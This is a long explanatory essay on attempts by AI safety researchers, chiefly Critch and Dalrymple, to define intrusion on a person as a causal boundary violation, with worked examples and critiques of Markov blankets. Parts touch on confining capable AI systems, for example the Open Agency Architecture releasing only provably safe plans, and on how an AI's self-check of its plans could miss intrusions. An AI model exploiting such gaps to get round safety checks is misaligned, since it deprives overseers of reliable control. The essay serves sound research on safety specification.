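# Defining intrusion and harm as the breakdown of a causal abstraction

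## The question, and the causal ideas it rests on

People usually explain intrusion and harm in terms of what the affected person wants. A burglar and a dinner guest both walk through the front door, but the owner wants only the guest inside. Since 2022, a small group of AI safety researchers has looked for a definition based only on causes and effects, without reference to wishes. In this approach, a person's boundary consists of the channels, chiefly the senses and muscles, through which the person and the surroundings ordinarily affect each other. An act intrudes when it gets past the boundary some other way. Two of the researchers have tried to make this idea exact. Andrew Critch measures the information that reaches the inside without passing through the senses. David Dalrymple considers whether an act makes a simplified causal model of the person less accurate at predicting.

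### Seven questions

Chris Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, a January post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that much of what we mean by an agent's safety is the preservation of its membrane, Lakin's word for a boundary. A bacterium dies if its membrane breaks, a nation loses its sovereignty if an army crosses its border, and a mind loses its integrity if it cannot keep manipulation out. A reader replied by asking what counts as "piercing" a membrane, and listed seven cases:

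1. speaking, and so distracting someone, without touching them in any other way
2. destroying all of a person's sources of food without touching the person's body
3. having a cure for a dying person and not sharing it
4. enclosing a house completely in concrete while its occupant is inside
5. giving someone, for free, food that they would have bought anyway
6. offering a bad trade, knowing that the other person will accept it because of an advertisement they have just seen
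7. doing the same after showing them the advertisement oneself

Physical contact is a poor test of how serious an intrusion is. Speech moves the listener's eardrum through the air, so a remark across the room acts on the body more directly than a concrete shell built around the house, but nearly everyone would consider the shell more serious.

Damage is no better as a criterion. The person without food and the person without the cure may both die, but somebody destroyed the food, while the owner of the cure did nothing. To tell these cases apart, a definition needs a baseline, which is the alternative course of events used to judge an act's effects. If the baseline is a world in which the agent does nothing, the destroyer has made things worse and the owner of the cure has changed nothing. If it is a world in which people help when they easily can, withholding the cure also looks like harm.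 Whoever chooses the baseline therefore takes a side, intentionally or not, in an old moral dispute over whether failing to help counts as harm.

Preferences are an imperfect guide, although they sort much of the list correctly. People want the free food and the cure, and they do not want the concrete. But preferences would also make every unwelcome remark an intrusion, unless we added a rule about which unwelcome things count. They do not settle the advertising cases either, because the buyer wants the trade when making it, and the complaint is that the advertisement produced that want. We would first have to decide whether to use the buyer's preferences from before the advertisement or after it.

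Another reader of Lakin's post doubted that any definition could pass such tests, suspecting that for any given membrane one could easily describe ways to torture or destroy the agent without piercing it. A person could block all of them by declaring their entire state to be the membrane. But then people would pierce one another's membranes constantly, and only implied consent would make some of these piercings tolerable, which brings preferences back in. A further commenter fairly objected that the suspicion had no general argument behind it. Still, it describes the two ways a definition can go wrong, by allowing serious harms or by forbidding ordinary interactions.

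### Why leave preferences out

People outside this group also have doubts about preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people would want, and argues for going beyond theories that treat human preferences as basic. It lists difficulties that even supporters of the preference-based approach concede: somebody has to combine many people's preferences, some people have anti-social preferences, preferences change, and behaviour is an uncertain guide to them.

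*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes AI researcher Critch's aim of treating boundaries as "more fundamental than preferences", so that a boundary is not just one more thing a person happens to want respected. Critch defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of a physical or abstract space. Examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. An arbitrary rule or social norm does not qualify. Critch starts with boundaries because different observers can check a boundary by measuring how much information crosses it, whereas they have to infer preferences from behaviour.

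Lakin makes the same point with the bacterium. Respecting a bacterium means leaving its membrane undisturbed, which does not require working out what the bacterium would like. The example makes the idea look somewhat easier to apply than it is, because a biologist can see a bacterium's membrane under a microscope but nobody can see the boundary of a human mind that way. Lakin also aims only for a bare minimum of safety, in which someone whose membrane stays whole remains alive and in control of what lies inside it, though their life may still go badly. Lakin does not claim that intact membranes are all there is to safety.

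In December 2022 Dalrymple, a software engineer known online as davidad, proposed the Open Agency Architecture, a scheme for confining very capable AI systems and releasing only those of their plans that provably meet certain safety criteria. The scheme needs a list of forbidden outcomes precise enough for a machine to check. Dalrymple hypothesized that the list could be fairly short, and that a catastrophe for humanity becomes unlikely if a set of features that humans can understand all stay near zero. Violations of boundaries were his leading candidates for the list. In a January 2023 comment, which the compilation reproduces, he called defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings his current favourite among possible targets for AI, and much less ambitious than "human values".

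An April 2023 explanation of the plan, also in the compilation, shows how much less ambitious it is. Dalrymple expected rules of this kind to protect people from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer. A tumour grows inside the person's boundary, so a system would have to cross the boundary to remove it. He could accept that gap because the plan was meant to prevent catastrophe, and a rule can serve that purpose without addressing most of medicine or ethics.

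In February 2024 Dalrymple set out his goal more fully in a dialogue with Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024). He wanted to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, "at the most ambitious", against excluding humans from cooperation. He took this division from the philosopher Garrett Cullity, whose *Concern, respect, and cooperation* (2018) treats concern for others' welfare, respect for their self-expression and cooperation in worthwhile joint activity as three independent foundations of morality. Other philosophers have tried to derive all of morality from one of the three or to combine them under a single principle. Hurka (2018), reviewing the book, places it in the tradition of W. D. Ross, who held that several distinct duties bear on what we should do and that none of them settles the matter alone.

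The borrowing creates a difficulty for the project because, if the foundations are independent, a single measure of intrusion may not track them all. Destroying someone's food mainly harms their welfare, while a manipulative advertisement may show disrespect without affecting welfare. Cooperation fits least well. When Lakin asked for an example, Dalrymple suggested using boundaries to pick out the humans in a model of the world, then defining a cooperative game in which those humans count as players. The AI system would have to treat them as players even if it could predict their inner workings well enough to treat them as part of the environment. The boundary in this example identifies people, and they can be excluded without anyone crossing it. Dalrymple added that he had not thought much about this direction.

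### Causal models, interventions and Markov blankets

Both proposals use tools from the mathematical study of causation. A causal model consists of a set of variables and an equation for each one that determines its value from its direct causes, usually with random noise added. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) gives a small, invented example that illustrates all the ideas needed here. Blood contains two kinds of cholesterol, HDL and LDL, and each can be high or low. LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, independently of each other. In the example, high HDL also raises the risk of another illness, called Disease 1, from 0.2 to 0.9.

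An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding its usual causes. To represent one, we copy the model, replace the variable's equation with the chosen value, and leave every other equation unchanged. Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. In the example, if a doctor learns that a patient has heart disease, the probability that the patient's HDL is high falls from 0.20 to about 0.07, because people with high HDL seldom get the disease. If someone could instead give a randomly chosen person heart disease, the probability that this person's HDL is high would stay at 0.20, because in the model the disease has no effect on the blood.

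A Markov blanket around part of a system is a set of variables that, once known, make the inside and the outside statistically independent. In the same example, HDL is a Markov blanket for Disease 1. Disease 1 affects 34% of the population but only about 25% of people with heart disease, again because few of them have high HDL. Knowing whether a patient has heart disease therefore helps predict Disease 1. But once the doctor has measured HDL, the risk of Disease 1 is 90% or 20% depending on the result, and knowing whether the patient has heart disease doesn't change it.

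A person's Markov blanket would consist of everything the person perceives and does. Given a complete record of both, the state of the street outside should reveal nothing more about the person's thoughts. Real bodies satisfy this only approximately, because heat, germs and radiation can get in without being perceived, which is one reason Critch's definition uses approximate separation. Critch's measure starts from the blanket, which is defined by probabilities, or what one variable reveals about another. Dalrymple's definition depends instead on interventions, which describe what happens when somebody changes something.

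### When a simpler model gives the right answer

People predict a person's behaviour using an abstraction rather than the positions of atoms. An abstraction is a simpler causal model, together with a map that assigns each state of the detailed model, called the concrete model, to a state of the simple one. A good abstraction should correctly predict the effects of interventions, and one can test this by comparing two procedures. The first intervenes in the concrete model, lets events run and then maps the result to the simple model. The second maps the starting state to the simple model and intervenes there. The abstraction holds if both procedures always give the same result.

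Total cholesterol fails the test. The map from detail to summary sets the total to low when HDL and LDL are both low, high when both are high, and medium when only one is high. The table gives the risks in Spirtes and Scheines's example and in a variant they use for contrast.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease | Risk in the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
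| high | low | medium | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| low | high | medium | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| high | high | high | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Researchers who measure only total cholesterol might find in survey data that about 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease, and build a simple model in which a medium total means a risk of 0.61. If a treatment then sets a patient's total to medium by raising HDL and lowering LDL, the patient's risk is 0.1. If it does the reverse, the risk is 0.8. The simple model is off by 0.51 in the first case and 0.19 in the second. This gap between the simple model's prediction and the translated result of the concrete model is the abstraction error.

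A better estimate would not help, because even the prediction with the smallest worst-case error, 0.45, is off by 0.35 whichever treatment the patient gets. The problem is the variable, since "set total cholesterol to medium" can describe more than one intervention. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. They suggest that an honest analyst could report both possible effects, weight them by how likely each treatment is, or answer "can't tell". A randomised trial would hide the problem, because it would produce one number and nothing in the data would show that the result depended on which drug or diet the researchers had used.

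In the variant, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. Both ways of reaching a medium total give a risk of 0.3, so total cholesterol is a good variable for predicting heart disease. It remains a bad one for predicting Disease 1, where the risk is 0.9 or 0.2 depending on how the total is reached. Whether an abstraction is good therefore depends on the question. For example, a model of a person that predicts shopping well may predict illness badly.

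HDL and LDL summarize many possible arrangements of molecules. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, a post explaining 2017 work by Rubenstein and colleagues, points out that they work as causal variables in this example because every arrangement with the same HDL and LDL has the same effect on heart disease. We justify each model by a more detailed one until we reach a model we already trust, such as physics. The post grew out of a worry about an algorithm for finding agents in a causal model. The algorithm works well once someone supplies convenient variables, but choosing those variables is much of the work of finding agents.

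The same problem arises with models of people. Suppose a simple model of a driver says that seeing a red light leads to braking. Many bodily states count as "sees a red light", and the model works as long as the differences between them do not affect what the driver does. A sedative in the driver's coffee makes those differences matter, so the driver sees the light and does not brake. Dalrymple's definition counts such a failure as an intrusion when somebody's act causes it. In the cholesterol example, however, the error does not come from intrusion, because total cholesterol was a poor variable before anyone changed a patient's diet. A failed prediction is evidence of intrusion only if the model was sound to begin with, and somebody has to choose the model.

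### From 2022 to 2026

Critch published the four posts of the *«Boundaries» Sequence* between July and December 2022. Lakin's April 2024 newsletter records two workshops that year. The first, in February, had thirteen participants, including Critch and Dalrymple, and the second, in April, was more mathematical. According to the Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries*, participants at the April workshop were still negotiating what "system" and "dynamics" meant before they could get to "boundary violation".

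Dalrymple had meanwhile started Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that grew to £59 million. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, took a different approach to harm, proposing to limit the probability that an AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Ammann (2026), in the second version of *Safeguarded AI*, keeps the comparison with doing nothing, makes no use of boundaries around persons, and redirects the programme towards tools for verifying software, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists Nora Ammann as director and Dalrymple as technical advisor, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

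## First proposal: intrusion as information that bypasses the senses

In the third part of the *«Boundaries» Sequence*, Critch defines a boundary as an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because one part carries influence outwards and another carries it inwards, and approximate because some influence leaks past both. Critch's main contribution is a way to measure this leakage.

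### Splitting the world into four parts

Critch starts from the complete state of the world at one moment, in full physical detail, and treats history as a chain of such states in which each depends only on the one before. The state then divides into four parts:

- V, the inside of the living system, which Critch calls the viscera
- A, the part of the boundary that the inside mainly controls, which we can read as the system's actions
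- P, the part of the boundary that the environment mainly controls, which we can read as its perceptions
- E, the environment, meaning everything else

Every detail of the world must belong to exactly one of the four parts. The parts do not have to be regions of space, so the pressure on the soles of someone's feet can belong to P wherever that person is standing.

With a perfect boundary, the inside and the environment influence each other only through perceptions and actions. Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, which restates the definition in plain language, gives the example of a light. The light activates the eyes, which are part of the boundary, and the eyes send information to the brain. In the other direction, people express their thoughts in words and actions, and others respond to those. Between one moment and the next, the environment does not directly change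 the inside or the actions, and the inside does not directly change the perceptions or the environment.

Scott Garrabrant, who had developed a related theory of agents, objected that some parts of a boundary seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. Critch suggested using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result, to calculate how much each side controls a part, then assigning the part to the side that controls it more. Garrabrant granted that this produces a division, but doubted that the resulting categories would be natural.

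Whether something counts as an intrusion can depend on the choice of categories. Physical influences travel through space, so a needle entering an arm is at some moment in the skin. If the needle still counts as part of E, the drug goes straight from the environment to the inside. If it counts as part of P, because it is in the boundary and the environment controls it, the drug has arrived through "perception" and bypassed nothing. To get the intended answer, someone has to decide beforehand that P contains only what the person senses. The length of the time steps matters too, because with long steps the needle can pass through the skin between one state and the next. Critch mentions that later work could add a setting for step length, but doesn't consider it crucial.

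### Infiltration, exfiltration and the decision rule

Infiltration is information about the environment that reaches the inside or the actions without passing through perception:

Infiltration = Aggₜ I( Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

The letter I stands for conditional mutual information. Suppose we know a person's present inside state, actions and perceptions, and want to predict their next inside state and action. The conditional mutual information is how much our uncertainty would fall, on average, if we also learned the present state of the environment. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Agg is any method of combining the values for different moments, such as taking their average or maximum.

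Exfiltration is the mirror image:

Exfiltration = Aggₜ I( Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

Exfiltration measures how much a person's internal state would help us predict what happens around them next, given that we already know their actions, perceptions and surroundings. A machine that read thoughts directly from the brain would increase it. Lakin associates exfiltration with a loss of privacy and defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket.

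Lakin accepts that some leakage is unavoidable, but argues that people actively try to reduce it. They would get better immunity if it were easy, and would try to evade someone who could predict them too well. This seems true of people, but it explains why leakage matters by appealing to what people want, which the definition was meant to avoid.

Critch also connects infiltration to how well an observer can describe the person. A decision rule takes the person's present inside state, action and perception, and gives probabilities for the next inside state and action. It ignores the environment, so using it to predict a person assumes that the environment affects them only through perception. The rule's description error is the gap between its probabilities and the true ones. Critch offers two measures of this gap. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extra surprise that someone relying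 on the rule should expect, and the Wasserstein distance is how far one would have to shift the rule's probabilities to match the true ones. Neither measures the quality of the person's decisions, so a rule that correctly predicts a drunk driver's swerving has a low error.

If a decision rule has no error, there is no infiltration. Such a rule gives the true probabilities of what the person will do next without using the environment, so those probabilities must be the same whatever the environment is like. Learning about the environment therefore cannot improve the prediction, and the mutual information is zero. When error is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the smallest average error that any rule can achieve at a given moment equals the infiltration at that moment.

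Critch also counts something as a living system only if its decisions keep the rule valid, which a decision to walk off a cliff would not do. A matching "situation rule" describes the environment, which has to stay hospitable enough for the system to survive. Critch doesn't treat every crossing as a violation, and exempts two paramecia that open up to each other to exchange DNA.

### A drug that forces a belief

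An invented example shows how the measure behaves. A person watches a lamp that is on half the time. Their next belief about the lamp matches what they see with probability 0.9. Someone else sometimes injects them with a drug that makes them believe the lamp is on, whatever they see. The syringe is part of E, and the injections are independent of the lamp's state. The person's earlier beliefs and actions play no role, so we can leave them out.

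Suppose the person gets the drug half the time. When the lamp is off, they believe it is on with probability 0.1 without the drug and 1 with it, or 0.55 overall. An observer who knows only that the person sees an unlit lamp has 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the belief. Learning whether the person got the drug lowers this to 0.23 bits on average, a reduction of 0.76 bits. When the lamp is on, the person would probably believe it was on even without the drug, so the reduction is only 0.05 bits. Infiltration is the average of the two reductions, about 0.41 bits.

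The same calculation gives very different results when the injections become rarer or more common.

| How often the person gets the drug | Infiltration in bits |
|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.02 |
| 50% of the time | 0.41 |
| 90% of the time | 0.21 |
| always | 0 |

Each injection affects the person in the same way in every row. The measure averages over how often intruders act, so it does not measure a single act. Dividing by the number of injections doesn't fix this, since it gives 1.7 bits per injection in the first row and 0.8 in the second.

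The last row is the strangest, because a person who always gets the drug suffers no infiltration. The drug is always present, so an observer learns nothing by checking for it. The decision rule "always believes the lamp is on" now describes the person perfectly, so under the best-fitting rule, the intrusion counts as part of what the person is like.

This would be a serious problem if an AI system used infiltration to test its own plans. Suppose the system considers injecting someone at noon, and calculates the infiltration in the future that would follow. In that future the injection is certain, so it carries no information and adds nothing to the total. The designers could instead tell the system to use a reference set of possible histories in which people only sometimes get injections. But they would have to choose the set, and the table shows how much the result depends on that choice.

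Rare catastrophes also score very low. An event with a one-in-a-million chance at each moment can contribute at most about 0.00002 bits, however deadly it is. Using the maximum over time instead of the average would not help, because the figure for each moment is already an average over possible histories.

Critch's original purpose was to define a living system's boundary, and an average suits that purpose well, because a membrane that hardly ever lets anything through is a good membrane. The problem arises when we use a measure of how well a boundary usually holds to judge particular acts.

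One critic ran into the same problem when considering how to measure infiltration in Lenia, a simulated world in which patterns move around and keep their shape. If the chosen histories contain a single glider in empty space, many ways of dividing up that world will have low infiltration because nothing is there to get in. Identifying the glider's real boundary requires histories in which, for example, bullets fly at the glider and it survives. The critic concluded that the histories should come from the world's stable mechanisms, such as a gun that fires in random directions, and that a definition of boundaries should therefore be based on causes and interventions.

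### Whether a blanket can follow someone who moves

Sam Eisenstat argued that a Markov blanket cannot follow a person who walks around, in an argument published by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. It starts from a graph of the physical world in which each node stands for the properties of one small region of space at one moment. A blanket, in the usual sense, is a set of nodes in this graph that stays the same whatever happens. This works for an animal that sits still or follows a fixed path, because we can draw the blanket around the nodes that it will occupy.

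A grasshopper has no fixed path, because it may jump left or right depending on what it senses. A blanket that includes both possible landing places contains empty air, while one that includes only the regions where the grasshopper is certain to be misses it after the jump. Almost everything we would call an agent moves in response to its surroundings, so the problem is general.

Demski's post argues that it is a mathematical error to draw the blanket after learning which way the grasshopper went, because a Markov blanket is a fact about the probabilities in the model before anyone fills in what happened. If we fill in everything, any set of nodes qualifies as a blanket, since facts we already know are trivially independent of one another. We could instead build a graph with a node for the grasshopper at each moment, wherever it goes, but we would have to find the grasshopper first, and then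 we would no longer need a blanket to pick it out.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that the argument defines a blanket too narrowly. A blanket can be any random variable that makes the inside and the outside independent, and need not be a set of nodes. The temperature and lighting at the surface of the grasshopper's skin could be part of such a variable. They are well-defined quantities, even though they depend on the physical facts in a complicated way because the skin is in different places in different histories. Demski came to agree and marked the post as no longer endorsed, explaining that it had wrongly assumed a blanket must fit neatly into a causal graph. According to Demski, Eisenstat was somewhat satisfied but thought the reply raised further questions.

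Critch's definition is already in terms of features instead of regions of space, so it can use Wentworth's reply. But Demski pointed out a problem with that reply. Critch wants a boundary with inputs and outputs. A causal graph provides them because its arrows show which way influence runs, but an arbitrary random variable does not come with arrows. We do not know what it would mean to intervene on "the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the grasshopper is". We could warm the grasshopper or move it somewhere warmer, and these might affect it differently, just as different ways of reaching a medium total cholesterol affect a person differently.

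If infiltration is above zero, the environment directly affects the inside, because infiltration relates the environment now to the inside a moment later, and the four parts in Critch's formula describe the whole world, so no hidden factor can influence both. This no longer holds when the variables only summarise the world, as they must in any study of real people. Suppose two neighbours caught the same virus at a party, and our variables leave out the virus. One neighbour's fever today then helps predict the other's fever tomorrow, so we would measure infiltration from one to the other although neither infected the other. Critch left summarised versions of the variables for a later post.

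A more radical response is to stop looking for a fixed set of variables for an agent. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2017) defines an entity as a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Such a pattern can include the grasshopper's jump to the left in one history and to the right in another. This definition identifies what persists, but we would still need a separate account of what counts as getting past the entity's boundary.

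### Whether the boundary is in the world or in the model

Markov blankets were already central to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which uses them as the boundaries of living things. The principle is a mathematical framework in which organisms persist by minimising a quantity related to surprise. After drafting the definition, Critch found a nearly identical four-part diagram in a 2022 book on Friston's approach. Critch disagrees with the assumption that living things minimise surprise, and thinks it more likely that they persist by keeping themselves working as decision-makers. But both approaches assume that Markov blankets can pick out real boundaries, which Friston's critics have questioned.

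*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed criticism. It distinguishes two uses of the term "Markov blanket". "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced the concept, are a tool for calculating with a model. "Friston blankets" are meant to be physical boundaries between organisms and their surroundings. The paper argues that the success of Pearl blankets in statistics does not support claims about Friston blankets, and that those claims need philosophical premises of their own.

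The main example is a simulation that Friston published in 2013 as a model of how life might have begun. Particles drift in a viscous fluid and affect one another over short distances, mechanically and electrochemically. Friston recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically, chose the eight most densely connected ones as the "internal" particles, and worked out their Markov blanket. In a picture of the simulation, the blanket particles surround the internal ones like a cell membrane.

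Bruineberg and colleagues do not find this surprising. The particles are close together and interact mainly with their neighbours, so those that interact with a given cluster will surround it. They also ask why Friston used only the electrochemical forces to construct the network, when the simulation included mechanical ones as well. Most importantly, they point out that Friston had to decide which particles were inside before he could calculate the blanket. In their example, an abstract network of twenty variables, choosing one variable as internal gives a blanket of six others, and choosing one of those six instead gives a different blanket.

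*How to determine the boundaries of the mind* (Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, 2021) uses Markov blankets to argue that a mind has several nested boundaries and can sometimes include objects in the environment. If so, taking someone's notebook could be an intrusion on their mind. Many people might welcome that result, but defining intrusion would then require settling where the mind ends, which philosophers have long disputed.

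These criticisms weaken Critch's case for starting with boundaries instead of preferences. Observers can agree on the amount of infiltration once they agree on how to divide the world into V, A, P and E, but the formula does not specify that division. A sealed jar of air also has low infiltration. Critch's requirement that a living system make decisions that preserve it rules out the jar, but probably does not determine whether a person's clothes or phone count as part of them.

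### Finding boundaries in data

Two recent projects try to find the division automatically. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, work within Friston's framework but accept part of the criticism. They note that every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment, so having one isn't enough to make something an object. They add a principle of simplicity and look for the division that gives the most compact description of how the whole system behaves.

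Their algorithm labels each element at each moment as internal, boundary or environment. The labels can change over time, but an element must be part of the boundary before it can change from internal to environment, or back. An object can therefore move or replace its matter, as a flame does when it burns along a fuse. Earlier critics had used flames as a counterexample to blankets. In a simulated fuse, the algorithm usually labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary. It also correctly stopped tracking the flame when it went out. On some runs it produced less sensible labels, such as treating the burned part of the fuse as the object, but these runs scored worse on the measure Beck and Ramstead used to choose between runs.

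Their other tests show why a good description may not be enough to define intrusion. In one, the algorithm found two ways to divide up Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that knock one another back and forth. In the more common division, the object was whichever balls were moving, so it jumped from one end of the row to the other. In the second, the stationary balls were the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Both divisions are reasonable, but they place different balls inside the object.

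In another test, simulated particles formed something like a cell, with a membrane and a nucleus. When the membrane grew rotating, tail-like structures, the algorithm gave it a new label, as though a different object had replaced it. This may be useful for describing the simulation, but a definition of intrusion has to treat a victim as the same individual before and after a drastic change. Beck and Ramstead say that their labels are useful for prediction and data compression and have no special metaphysical significance. They also warn that this version of the algorithm, which assumes linear dynamics, can divide systems sensibly but does not reliably predict them.

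The second project, Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), is aimed more directly at finding agents. Its program starts from a table of unlabelled measurements over time, discards inactive variables and groups the rest by how much information they share. It then tests whether each group has a Markov blanket, allowing a small amount of leakage. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer groups. Once a grouping passes, the program sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states.

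Zarncke tried this on simple simulated agents in a shared environment. When agents interacted or used the same resources, the program soon merged them into one. It also merged agents that behaved identically, such as solar panels in different places that responded to the same sunlight. Variables that rarely changed were easy to misclassify. The merging of interacting agents is the most worrying result for a theory of intrusion, because people who live together share food, money and conversation. If a method treats a household as one agent, nothing one member does to another can cross a boundary.

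The method does not yet work on real-world data, and it is especially hard to apply to people because nobody can observe enough of what happens inside them. It can also put the boundary in the wrong place if a common cause goes unmeasured. Zarncke notes that an experimenter who could intervene in the simulation could work out its causal structure directly, much as people prod something to see whether it moves away.

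## Second proposal: intrusion as a rise in a model's prediction error

Dalrymple's definition starts from an existing simplified causal model of a person, so it does not require finding the person's boundary in data. An act intrudes if it makes that model's predictions less accurate. Dalrymple gave the definition in January 2024, in a comment under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* that answered the seven questions about piercing. A month later, in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he credited the mathematical details of boundaries to Critch, so he probably did not see his own definition as a rival theory. Unlike Critch's measure, though, it uses a summary of the world and applies to single acts.

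### The definition clause by clause

Boundaries divide the variables of an abstract causal model. In Dalrymple's words, they "are not partitions of physical space". In a model of a person, some variables might describe the surroundings, and others what the person perceives, believes and does. The surroundings influence perceptions, perceptions influence beliefs, beliefs influence actions, and actions influence the surroundings. The boundary is the absence of any arrow directly from the surroundings to beliefs or actions. We can call this the bounded model.

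Physical contact therefore has no special importance. Dalrymple sees no fundamental difference between sound and touch, because a remark and a tap on the shoulder both reach the person through the senses. But an anaesthetic gas reaches the brain through the lungs and blood, a route the model leaves out. As with the needle in Critch's scheme, the modeller still has to decide what counts as sensing.

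Piercing a boundary means causing the bounded model's prediction error to rise "counterfactually", compared with what would have happened otherwise. Without this comparison, anyone hard to predict would count as a victim. The concrete model determines both courses of events, but somebody has to choose the baseline, and the choice matters most when a person is already imprisoned.

Even an excellent model of an unharmed person makes mistakes, because people misread signs and change their minds for no visible reason. Dalrymple therefore measures the bounded model's error relative to "the best augmented abstraction", which is the most accurate model that has the same variables, divided up in the same way, but allows any causal influence across the boundary. The difference between the two models' errors shows how much accuracy the bounded model loses by leaving those influences out, so mistakes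 that both models make don't count.

Critch's four parts describe the entire world in full detail, so any change that a drug makes inside a person is a change in V. Dalrymple's variables are summaries, so a drug could alter thousands of things in the brain without changing any variable in the model. Summaries make the definition easier to use, because nobody can write down the full state of a brain, but they make the result depend on how the modeller translates brain states into beliefs. Dalrymple also objects to Critch's use of a single clock for the whole world. He would rather specify only which events causally precede which others.

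### A formula for intrusion

Dalrymple gives his definition only in words. The following formula is a reconstruction:

excess(a) = error of the bounded model under act a − error of the augmented model under act a

intrusion(a) = excess(a) − excess(baseline)

The excess error is the part of the bounded model's error that would disappear if the model allowed direct influences across the boundary. An act intrudes if it raises the excess error above its baseline.

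The formula needs a measure of error, which Dalrymple does not specify. A natural choice is log loss, which measures in bits how surprising an event was. The loss is 1 bit if the model gave the event a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if it gave a probability of 1/8. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) give a reason to prefer log loss in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*. They study how much a prediction improves with extra information, such as the information the augmented model has and the bounded one lacks. They require, roughly, that processing the data alone never makes the extra information more useful. They prove that log loss is the only measure that meets this requirement when the predicted quantity has more than two possible values. With two values, other measures also meet it.

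### The drug example again

In the earlier example, a person's belief about a lamp matches what they see with probability 0.9, and an injected drug makes them believe the lamp is on regardless of what they see. The bounded model predicts the belief from what the person sees. The augmented model also has an arrow from the syringe to the belief.

Suppose someone injects the person while the lamp is off. The bounded model assigned probability 0.1 to the belief that the lamp is on, so its loss is 3.32 bits. The augmented model assigned that belief probability 1, so its loss is zero and the bounded model's excess loss is 3.32 bits. Without an injection, the two models make identical predictions, so the excess is zero. The injection therefore scores 3.32 bits of intrusion.

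An undrugged person makes the same mistake one time in ten, believing that an unlit lamp is on. When this happens, the bounded model's loss is again 3.32 bits. The augmented model's loss is the same because nobody used the syringe, so the excess is zero. The formula therefore correctly distinguishes a drugged person from an undrugged one who holds the same false belief.

The result is less satisfactory if the lamp is on at the time of the injection. The bounded model gave the belief a probability of 0.9, so the excess is only 0.15 bits. Forcing a belief that the person would probably have formed anyway barely raises the prediction error. But the drug has the same effect in both cases, because the person can no longer tell whether the lamp is on.

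We can fix this by also counting errors about what would happen under interventions. If the lamp is switched off after the injection, the bounded model predicts that the person will probably stop believing it is on, but the person will keep believing it. If we average over both positions of the switch, the injection scores 1.74 bits whether the lamp was on or off. The phrase "prediction error" allows either reading, but the purpose of a causal model is to predict the results of interventions.

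Unlike infiltration, this score does not depend on how common injections are, as long as the bounded model and the baseline stay the same.

The score measures how unexpected an effect is, which has little to do with how bad it is. Suppose an electrode makes someone's finger twitch, and the model gave that twitch a one-in-a-million chance. The excess is almost 20 bits, six times as much as for the false belief about the unlit lamp. If the model had given the twitch zero probability, the excess would be infinite. But forcing someone to sign a contract that they were almost certain to sign anyway scores close to zero, unless we count interventions.

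The excess can be negative for a single outcome. Suppose a different drug makes the person's belief random, and they look at a lit lamp and happen to believe it is on. The bounded model gave this a probability of 0.9 and the augmented model gave it 0.5, so the excess is −0.85 bits, as though the drug had protected them. In *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy*, Schamberg and Coleman (2018) discuss negative values in similar measures of influence and find it unclear how to interpret them. They distinguish the questions of whether dieting affects weight in general, whether eating salad made one person lose weight, and which diets are most informative about weight loss.

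Infiltration is about influence in general, like the question about dieting. Dalrymple's definition works better as a measure of how a particular act changes the probabilities of all the possible outcomes, like the question about which diets matter most. It may seem to be about what happened in one case, like the question about salad, but negative values arise on that reading. Averaged over the possible outcomes, the scrambling drug scores 0.74 bits when the lamp is on. This average cannot be negative as long as the augmented model gives the true probabilities.

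### Which data the bounded model should fit

These figures assume that the bounded model describes the person before anyone drugged them. Dalrymple does not say which data the model should fit. The table shows what happens if the modeller fits it to data from when the person was already getting the drug. The lamp is off throughout, and the augmented model includes the effect of the syringe.

| How often the person got the drug in the data | Excess with an injection, in bits | Average excess without one, in bits |
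|---|---|---|
| never | 3.32 | 0 |
| 50% of the time | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 90% of the time | 0.14 | 2.67 |

In the last row, the bounded model treats the drugged state as normal, so leaving the person alone produces much more excess error than injecting them. Relative to no injection, an injection scores about −2.5 bits of intrusion.

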